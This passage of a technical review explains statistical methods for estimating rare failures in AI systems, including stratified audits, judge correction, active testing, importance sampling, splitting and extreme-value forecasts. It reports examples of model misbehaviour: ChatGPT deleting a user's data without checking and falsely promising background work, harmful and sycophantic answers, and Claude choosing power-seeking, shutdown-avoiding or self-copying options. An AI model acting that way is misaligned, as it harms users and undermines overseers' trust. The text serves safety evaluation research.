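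Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested using automatic scores in place of the unknown rates. They used 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had already checked for support in the cited evidence. For each system, they sorted the answers into ten strata by automatic score, revealed only 250 of the human labels, and compared the resulting estimate with the true value. Allocating the labels by the variation the scores implied, instead of in proportion to stratum size, reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

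In one of the bad cases, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, implying that nearly all the answers there had support, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. Only 77% of its answers actually had support, so more labels would have been useful there. When the researchers made the scores artificially more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations across all their datasets.

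They recommend starting by dividing the pool by score and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. This is cautious, but for one system a random sample without strata had nearly three times the squared error. However, their outcomes were much more common than most safety failures. In the transcript example, proportional sampling would put only 20 of 2,000 readings in the flagged group. An auditor of rare failures has to oversample that group to see any, but can at least set a generous minimum sample for the groups that look safe.

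### Correcting a cheap judge with a few careful audits

An automated judge can often score every case in the pool for less than it costs a person to check a few thousand. The average score then has no sampling error, but the judge may be systematically wrong. The *difference estimator* corrects it with the average error on a random sample of $n$ cases that a careful auditor has checked. If $f_i$ is the judge's score for case $i$,

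$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the judge flags 5% of a large pool as failures. An auditor checks 2,000 random cases, including 110 that the judge had flagged. The auditor rejects 20 of those flags and finds ten failures that the judge missed, so the sample contains 100 failures, a rate of 5%. But the judge flagged 5.5% of the sample and only 5% of the pool, so the sample probably contains slightly too many failures. In the sample, the judge overcounted failures by a net ten in 2,000 cases, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 5% rate for the pool gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.54 points, compared with 0.96 for the sample alone. Matching that margin without the judge would take about 6,300 audits.

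Machine-learning researchers call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the method's formula for an average is the same one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and argues that the newer literature doesn't fully acknowledge this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does state, though, that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. The survey literature matters to auditors because it includes a developed theory of how to allocate careful checks across strata.

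The method's precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses this precision in terms of the judge's rates of false alarms and missed failures, and the result implies that the method can be imprecise when failures are rare. In the example of a million transcripts, if the 200 estimated failures are the only ones and all are flagged, treating each of the 10,000 flags as a predicted failure produces 9,800 wrong predictions. Correcting the predictions with a random sample then gives an estimate with nearly 50 times the variance of one that uses the same sample and ignores the classifier.

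A tuned version of the estimator multiplies the predictions by a number chosen to minimise the variance. Mozer explains that this number shrinks towards zero when predictions are poor. Here it would be about 0.02, and the variance would be only about 2% lower than if the classifier were ignored. Using the same flags to choose which transcripts to read works far better. With 2,000 readings, the standard error is about 316 failures for a plain random sample. For the even split between flagged and unflagged transcripts, it is about 42, provided the unflagged group contains no failures.

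An auditor can favour suspicious cases and still estimate the failure rate by dividing the judge's error on each audited case by the probability of selecting that case. In the usual version, the auditor selects each case independently, so the number of audits varies from one draw to the next. Skalnes and Oberst fix the number in advance and prove that this never increases the variance in large samples. They also warn that a plain random sample can beat a weighted one when the predictions behind the weights are very bad. The gains from better sampling and from correcting the estimate with the judge's scores don't simply add up. After Liu and colleagues had sampled from ten score strata, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5.3%.

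To compare models, the auditor has to estimate the judge's error separately for each one. Suppose the judge overstates an old model's failure rate by one percentage point and a new model's by 0.2. If the auditor estimates one average error from both models and subtracts it from each rate, the comparison will be biased by 0.8 points in the new model's favour. Mozer shows that collecting more careful labels does not reduce this bias.

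### Letting a model choose the next case

So far the auditor has fixed the selection probabilities before reading any cases. In *active testing*, a second model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the system is likely to be wrong, and the auditor can update those predictions as labels arrive. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for models that classify images or predict numbers. The auditor draws each case with a probability proportional to its expected error, checks the true answer and corrects for the uneven draw. If the surrogate predicted every error perfectly, a single draw would give the exact average error. Real surrogates are much less accurate, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

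The correction resembles Horvitz-Thompson weighting but allows the probabilities to change after each draw. With $N$ cases in the pool and $M$ planned labels, the weight on the $m$-th case drawn is

$$w_m = 1+\frac{u_m-q_m}{q_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the auditor drew that case from those remaining, and $u_m$ is the probability it would have had if all the remaining cases were equally likely. A case drawn with the same probability as all the others gets a weight of one, and a case that the surrogate favoured gets less. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability for every case, so that a badly wrong surrogate can't produce enormous weights.

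For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image collections and about half as many on a harder one, CIFAR-100. But it did worse than random sampling when an image classifier trained on only 250 examples served as its own surrogate, with its uncertainty used to pick the test cases. In another experiment, a classifier was highly confident about some of its worst mistakes, so an auditor who picked cases by its uncertainty would rarely have found them. Using a group of separately trained models as the surrogate avoided most of this problem because the models made different mistakes.

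Retraining a surrogate after each label takes a lot of computation for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could guide the testing of one ten times larger. Across four text-classification tasks, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling.

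The method failed in one setting, where a large surrogate guided the testing of an equally large model on film-review sentiment. The cause was incorrect human labels. Of the 45 cases where the tested model appeared most wrong, 75% were mislabelled. Searching for cases where a good model disagrees with the labels will find labelling mistakes as well as model mistakes. An audit of rare failures has the same weakness if its judge is unreliable.

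An auditor normally runs such a test only once, so can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues therefore estimate its error by resampling the weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs after the first 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee because the resampling ignores the dependence between successive choices. A more important limitation for safety audits is that these tasks involved ordinary classification errors. If a surrogate was trained on nothing like a one-in-a-million failure, it may give such cases only the minimum selection probability, leaving the auditor to look for them by reading apparently safe cases at random.

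*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses active selection to measure a fairness gap, the difference between two groups of people in how well a model ranks, for example, toxic comments above harmless ones. The auditor trains two small surrogate models to match all the answers seen so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the inputs where the surrogates disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together.

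On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately made biased, this method needed 144 queries to measure the gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini to infer people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference for GPT-4.1-mini shrank to 148 queries against 212.

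These savings come with a weaker guarantee than Kossen and colleagues' method offers. Hartmann and colleagues always select the inputs with the most disagreement, so most inputs have no chance of selection in a given round and the auditor can't use selection probabilities to correct the result. The range between the two surrogates contains the true gap only if the surrogates are flexible enough to imitate the audited model. The range contained the true gap over 95% of the time in the hate-speech test, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues say auditors should treat the range as a practical guide, not a guarantee, when the surrogate and the audited model differ this much.

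### Searching real use through people's reactions

Classifiers and surrogates search for failures that resemble known ones. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI describes a search that uses people's reactions instead. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then check whether the model did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the cases by theme.

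In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without checking what the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and lost the data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. The first failure would be hard to identify without the user's reply, and a test with a single question and answer would probably miss the second.

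Sheahan gives only a relative figure for how common such failures are. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. That ratio could be the same whether one conversation in a hundred contained a violation or one in a million. The search was also tested on a collection with extra problem cases, so the share of violations in that collection doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use.

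The search may also miss many violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations are twice as common in those conversations as in the rest. Those conversations would then contain only 18% of all violations. To estimate an overall rate, OpenAI would have to judge random samples of both groups and weight the results. If violations are rare, even the best split between the two groups would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 1.4% compared with sampling them in proportion to size. A signal this weak is of little use for measuring a rate, even though it helped OpenAI find failures that nobody had thought to test for.

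## How can failures too rare to sample directly be measured?

Weighted sampling from a pool can only find failures already in it, and very rare failures are usually missing even from a large log. An auditor with access to the model can instead generate new answers in a way that makes failures much more common, then calculate how common they would be in normal use.

Statisticians have two main techniques for measuring failures too rare to sample directly. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the models. Multilevel splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, each of which is not very rare once the previous stage has been reached.

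### Importance sampling

A *proposal distribution* is a substitute distribution, richer in failures, from which an auditor samples before correcting the result by weights. For a language model, it is usually a modified copy of the model. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the original model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $g(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the proposal does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The query risk is then

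$$q(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,h(y)=\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}\,h(y)$$

The second sum is an average over answers from the proposal, so the auditor can draw $n$ answers from the proposal and estimate the query risk as

$$\hat q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The fraction is the answer's *weight*. Weighting by it serves the same purpose as dividing by the selection probability in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failing answer that the original model can.

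Suppose a chatbot asked about a medicine recommends an overdose once in 10,000 answers, and a modified copy does so half the time. If every overdose answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy, each one is given a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, meaning it counts as that fraction of a failure. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will recommend an overdose, so the estimated rate for the original is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Sampling the original chatbot directly would take about five million answers to be that precise, and 500 of its answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

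Real weights vary, often enormously. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the copy made each of 200 tokens just 10% likelier than the original model did, the whole answer would be about 190 million times likelier. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

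$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the proposal fails, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failing answers. It is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor, as in the overdose example. Making failures more common reduces the first term, but it can increase the second if the proposal concentrates on a few failing answers.

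In any weighted sample, one false alarm can dominate the estimate. In the overdose example, the harmless answers have an average weight of about 2, so a single false alarm among them would raise the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.41%.

### When the proposal misses a failure mode

Now suppose the chatbot also overlooks a dangerous interaction with another medicine in three of every 10,000 answers. The modified copy, which the auditor built to recommend overdoses, makes this mistake only once in a million answers.

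| Answer | Original model | Proposal | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an overdose | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Overlooks an interaction | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 300 |
| Neither | 0.9996 | about 0.5 | about 2 |

The true query risk is 4 in 10,000. But a sample of 500 answers from the proposal has a 99.95% chance of containing no interaction mistakes, in which case the auditor will estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Nothing in the sample suggests a problem. The overdose answers all have the same weight, so the calculated standard error is still about 4.5% of the estimate. The true standard error is about 3,000 times as large.

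The estimator is still unbiased. About one audit in 2,000 will include an interaction mistake, whose weight of 300 will raise the estimate to 60%. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates in all the other audits, but that doesn't help an auditor who runs the procedure only once.

A common diagnostic wouldn't catch this either. It checks whether the weights of all the answers, including harmless ones, average about 1. The missing failure mode lowers that average by 0.0003, while random variation in a sample of 500 moves it by about 0.045. Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size can also stay high while the proposal misses whole groups of failures, because the auditor can only calculate it from the weights of the sampled answers.

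The auditor could check the estimate by sampling 20,000 ordinary answers, which would contain eight failures on average if the risk were 4 in 10,000, but only two if it were 1 in 10,000. This check takes 40 times as many answers as the estimate did, and it is impractical for failures that occur once in a billion answers. Drawing half of the 500 answers from the original model and half from the copy would keep every weight below 2 and prevent the absurd overestimates, but the sample would still have a 93% chance of containing no interaction mistakes. The auditor could also build several proposals from different ideas about how the model might fail, but would still miss any failure mode that nobody had thought of.

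In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a very small model produces toxic text. The model, TinyStories-33M, has 33 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. They had it continue a story about a rhinoceros and counted a continuation as a failure if a classifier's toxicity score passed a threshold. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference rate of 4.4 failures per 100,000. Two methods that use proposals gave close estimates of 4.5 and 4.7.

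The researchers then lowered the threshold so that milder toxicity also counted, and reused the same samples. The reference rate rose to 28.9 per 100,000, but the two methods gave 12.1 and 11.3, about 60% too low. An auditor could build a new proposal for the wider definition, but would have no reason to if they didn't realize their original definition was too narrow.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score $s$ that rises as an output gets closer to failure, and a series of thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, the last of which marks the failure itself. The probability of failure is then a product of conditional probabilities:

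$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

Six levels with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a million. The auditor might start with 1,000 samples and keep the 100 or so that pass the first threshold. The auditor then copies those to get back to 1,000 and makes random changes that keep the copies above the threshold. The same process is repeated for each later level, so six levels take about 6,000 samples. If the samples at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million samples to be that precise. The copies resemble each other, however, so the true error is larger.

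The method depends on the score, and some failures are hard to score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data through a combination of commands. It is easy to define whether the data was deleted, but there is no natural measure of how close an agent came to deleting it. A score can also be misleading. If a chatbot's mistakes come from answers that look safe until the last sentence, a score based on alarming language will drop those answers at the first level, and the final estimate will leave them out, much as happens with a poor proposal.

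### Rare inputs

The earliest work of this kind on language models studied how often a random input leads to a particular output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton with formalising the problem and uses their test. In this test, the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so whether the target token appears depends only on the randomly chosen input. The target tokens stand in for failures because researchers can measure how rare they are, though they are not harmful in themselves.

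Wu and Hilton's input-space importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the target token, samples them more often, and weights the samples to correct for the oversampling. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no such input, so the estimate is zero.

Their other approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works with the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. It splits each activation into the part that makes the target token more likely and the remainder, then pairs the first part from each input with the remainder from every input. A thousand real inputs give a million combinations, some of which produce the target token even if none of the real inputs did. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which isn't quite true, and the method tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

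*Estimating Rare Events* adds a version of multilevel splitting that also works on activations. The score measures how far the target token is ahead of or behind its closest competitor. Moving through activations avoids searching through text, where a small change to one word can change the result drastically. However, the moves follow a statistical approximation of the model's real activations, and the method sometimes greatly underestimates the probability of a rare event when the approximation's tails are wrong.

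The test used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. That many inputs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain by about 50%.

Which method came out best depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, multilevel splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the result on the two-layer model was close to a tie. When underestimates counted much more, QLD won because it errs on the high side. One such score, the Itakura-Saito loss, compares an estimate $\hat q$ with the true value $q$:

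$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\ln\frac{q}{\hat q}-1$$

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates to fit known true values, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The newer paper's loss stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. An auditor deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but the same bias would be a nuisance to a developer deciding which of a hundred weaknesses to fix first.

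Importance sampling over inputs is hard to apply to real traffic because it needs the exact probability of each input, and nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given prompt. The model does compute the probability of each answer it writes, so most later work fixes the prompt and estimates its query risk.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The share of StrongREJECT requests with a harmful answer rose sharply for all five models Angell and colleagues tested when they sampled answers repeatedly.

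| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one answer per request, but not with 10,000. These counts depend on the judge's accuracy. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests that never lead to a harmful answer. The low count for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If its false alarms on Olmo's answers were spread evenly across requests, it can't have wrongly flagged many more than one harmless answer in 50,000. The judge may have made more mistakes on another model's answers.

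Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built proposals by steering the model, shifting its activations in a direction associated with answering harmful requests. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they may be unlike the ones the original model would give. To keep the proposal close to the original, they mixed the steered and original models' probabilities and switched to the original partway through an answer. The tokens after that point are equally likely under the proposal and the original, so they don't make the weights vary. The researchers used 10% of the requests to choose the best combination of settings, then used one proposal for all the requests.

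The resulting estimates matched reference estimates from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a query risk of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 ordinary but leading questions. The reduction in samples was largest where failures were rarest.

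The references are weak at that rarity. A prompt with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 answers, and Angell and colleagues left out prompts with a reference of zero when they compared the estimates one by one. The remaining prompts with that risk have an average reference of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Some of the estimates are also far too small to check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate of Phi-4's query risk is about five in a trillion. If Phi-4 fails in a way that the steered model rarely does, the true risk could be thousands of times higher and still produce no failures in 10,000 answers.

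### A test with reliable references

Yang and colleagues gave up realism so that they could measure their failures' true rates independently. Most of their 319 "failures" were harmless events, such as a certain token appearing in a short text. At each position in an ordinary text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears or the text ends, then averaging the totals over many texts, gives an unbiased estimate of how often it occurs, even if it never appears in any of those texts. The resulting reference rates were accurate to about 1%, even for events as rare as one in a billion.

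Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the original. It strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike steering, the training needs no examples of the event, but it does need a substitute signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. A signal that also rises for some harmless outputs only wastes samples, but if it doesn't rise for some kinds of failure, the proposal misses them and the penalty can't bring them back.

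The researchers judged each method by how many samples it needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. For tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), the method needed about 1,100 samples, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 texts, but the whole process still used about 1/950 as much computation as ordinary sampling.

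For common events, training takes more compute than it saves. The method used about 59 times as much compute as ordinary sampling when the event was three common words appearing in a given order, which had a rate of 0.26%. It matched ordinary sampling at a rate of roughly 1 in 30,000. It saved less compute when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal had to cover every order. The gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, than on GPT-2.

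These results, the best-checked in this line of work, show that a trained proposal can reach failures far too rare for ordinary sampling. They don't show that it would find every way a chatbot can give dangerous advice, because the substitute signals for single words were close to ideal. The accuracy standard is also loose enough that the auditor's method in the medicine example would have passed, even though it underestimated the query risk by a factor of four in 99.95% of audits because an entire failure mode was missing.

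### Staying with the original model

Liu and colleagues' own method, Weighted Ensemble sampling, applies splitting to answers while the model is still writing them. The original model writes all the text. At intervals, the auditor pauses a set of partial answers, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten look suspicious. The auditor divides the ten answers' total weight of 0.01 equally among 500 copies of them, giving each copy a weight of 0.00002, and cuts the other 990 down to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. The model then continues all 1,000, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the answers that fail. The estimate is unbiased however the auditor forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Because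 the method doesn't change the model, the auditor can also reuse the samples for a new definition of failure. In the rhinoceros test with the wider definition, estimates from the four versions that Liu and colleagues tried were off by between 1% and 14%.

This method saves far fewer samples than a good proposal does. On another children's-story prompt, where the reference rate was about 1.2 per 100,000, the best version did as well as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. Grouping unfinished stories only by their toxicity score did worse than ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story that later becomes toxic usually seem harmless. The better versions grouped stories by the model's internal activations at first and switched to the toxicity score later.

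Liu and colleagues report that their best versions also beat the methods that use proposals. Their average estimates were 1% to 4% away from the reference, compared with 10.5% and 34.7% for the proposal methods. Those percentages mean little, because the reference is based on about 13 failures and is uncertain by about 28%. The variation between runs is more informative. With 14,336 samples, the standard deviation of one estimate was 2.0 per 100,000 for the best version and 3.7 for the steering method. Steering did worse on this prompt than ordinary sampling, which would have given about 2.9.

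They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three categories of harmful request, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. In each category, their method's estimates were closer to the reference rate than the steering method's. However, ordinary sampling can measure failures this common, and each result comes from only five runs.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The adapted method cuts a complete text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, gradually favouring unusual texts. The researchers ran this process with several strengths of bias towards unusual texts and combined the results to estimate how often the original model would produce each kind of text.

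One study measured how often TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters, wrote stories that were very hard to read, which counts as a kind of failure for a model trained on children's stories. The main experiment used one prompt and 100-token continuations. With as many generated tokens as about four million ordinary samples, the study's method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did. Many of the least readable texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and one was about a friend called "Trurururu". The model gave such texts a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training stories.

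Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference against which to check their estimates for the rarest texts. When they doubled the length of the runs, some of these estimates changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers consider the estimates reliable only to the order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on their token events. It worked for moderately common events but recorded no occurrences of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. A process that keeps rewriting the end of an existing text can have difficulty reaching a completely different kind of failure.

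An outside auditor can use the basic version of this method through some commercial services, because it only requires having the model continue a text. Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both models, and steering also requires the model's weights, so outside auditors often can't use either.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation* also uses a less safe version of the model but does not use weights. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score called a logit. The auditor blends the logits of the two models in various proportions, measures the failure rate for blends that fail often enough to count, and extends the trend to the original model. Suppose blends with 40%, 60% and 80% of the original model fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. Each step reduces the rate tenfold, so the original model should fail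 about 0.01% of the time.

Counting failures in blended models is simple, and no single enormous weight can inflate the estimate. But the auditor has to assume that the trend stays straight where failures are too rare to observe. If the failure rate fell by an extra factor of ten between 80% and 100%, the estimate would be ten times too high.

A stronger objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. If the less safe chatbot recommends overdoses but hardly ever overlooks an interaction, overdoses will dominate the failures in every blend where failures are common. Extending the straight line will then give the original model's overdose rate of 1 in 10,000. Its interaction mistakes, at 3 in 10,000, make a noticeable difference only when the blend is nearly all original, and there the auditor has too few samples to detect them. Importance sampling leaves the same gap, and even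 a perfectly straight line through the measured points doesn't rule it out.

### From single prompts to the failure rate

An auditor can estimate the failure rate by drawing prompts at random, applying one of these methods to each and averaging the results. This helps much more when many prompts each have a small risk of failure than when a few rare prompts nearly always fail. Even if perfect measurements showed practically no risk for 300 random prompts, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of only 1% on the share of prompts that always fail.

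Rare failures are also harder to measure in longer interactions. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Their formula extends to conversations, but the auditor then needs a realistic simulation of the user, and the weights multiply over every turn. An agent that works for hours writes far more tokens than the 50 or 100 in the tests with the rarest events. Some researchers hope to avoid sampling by calculating failure rates from a model's internals. Others try to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among billions from the query risks of a few hundred.

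## Can a small audit predict the worst case in deployment?

Suppose an auditor has measured the query risk of 1,000 prompts, and the riskiest of them leads to a failure once in a million answers. Once deployed, the system will receive a billion prompts a day. Some of them will be riskier than any in the audit, and the auditor wants to know how much riskier.

Let $F$ be the share of the population whose query risk is at or below some threshold. If queries arrive independently, all $n$ of them stay at or below it with probability $F^n$. The chance that at least one exceeds it is therefore

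$$1-F^n$$

With $n=10{,}000$, the chance is 63% if $F=0.9999$ and 9.5% if $F=0.99999$. An audit of 1,000 queries will probably contain no query above the threshold in either case, so the two are hard to distinguish. An auditor who estimates $F$ by counting will then set it to 1, and the formula will give a chance of zero for any $n$. To do better, the auditor has to assume something about the shape of the distribution beyond the riskiest audited query.

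### Extending the tail

*Extreme value theory* is the part of statistics that deals with such assumptions. Its main theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of that highest value, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families. Jones and colleagues assume that query risk leads to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They first turn each query risk $q$ into a score:

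$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln q)$$

A risk of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, one in a thousand becomes −1.9, and one half becomes 0.4. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the Gumbel assumption implies that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the audit and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which they convert back into a risk. Jones and colleagues compare this to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

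On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the risk by the same factor. Suppose one audited query in 100 has a risk above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so one query in 10,000 should have a risk above $10^{-4.5}$. After five more tenfold increases, one query in a billion should have a risk above $10^{-1.07}$, or about 9%. The auditor would make this forecast without having seen any query that fails more than once in a million.

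The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the riskiest audited query had a risk of $10^{-5}$, a line through the same two positions would give 50% instead of 9%. At $10^{-7}$, it would give 0.07%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The case for the Gumbel family is also loose. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy, treating drawing more queries as a kind of optimisation similar to training, where a model's loss falls predictably as computation increases.

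### Forecasts from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract information about making or using it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used audits of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

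Measuring 1.9 million query risks by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. Instead, for each substance, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence that revealed a key ingredient or step, and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, without generating any answers. But many other sentences would reveal the same information, so this probability can be far lower than the real query risk. The axes of their charts go down to $10^{-40}$, and at that level an error of a factor of ten has no practical importance. For some forecasts they used the probability of the sentence's key word alone, given the words before it, which is usually higher.

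They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which assumes a bell curve with the average and spread of all the audit's scores. Ordinary queries largely determine that curve, even though the forecast is about extreme ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk, harmful sentences | 1.7 | 2.4 |
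| Share of queries above a risk threshold, key words | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, harmful sentences | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of queries above 50% risk, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The forecasts of the chance of at least one failure went up to 500,000 queries.

For harmful sentences, 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. When forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

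The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But they forecast the risk that one query in $n$ exceeds on average, and by the formula above, the highest of $n$ queries exceeds that value 63% of the time. Their forecasts therefore lean further towards overestimates than the 34% suggests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace part of this bias to the fit, which places each top score at a fixed rarity slightly below its average true rarity. This tends to make the fitted line too steep.

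The tests on misaligned choices used 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, such as to act as a medical assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The query risk was the probability of the misaligned option, which a model can compute directly. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no audited prompt has a risk above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

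Jones and colleagues also checked the stand-in on a smaller scale. They sampled 100 or 500 real answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while using the highest risk in the audit as the forecast was off by a factor of three. These results are encouraging, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and 500 answers are too few to reliably detect a risk much below 1 in 500.

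### One question, many wordings

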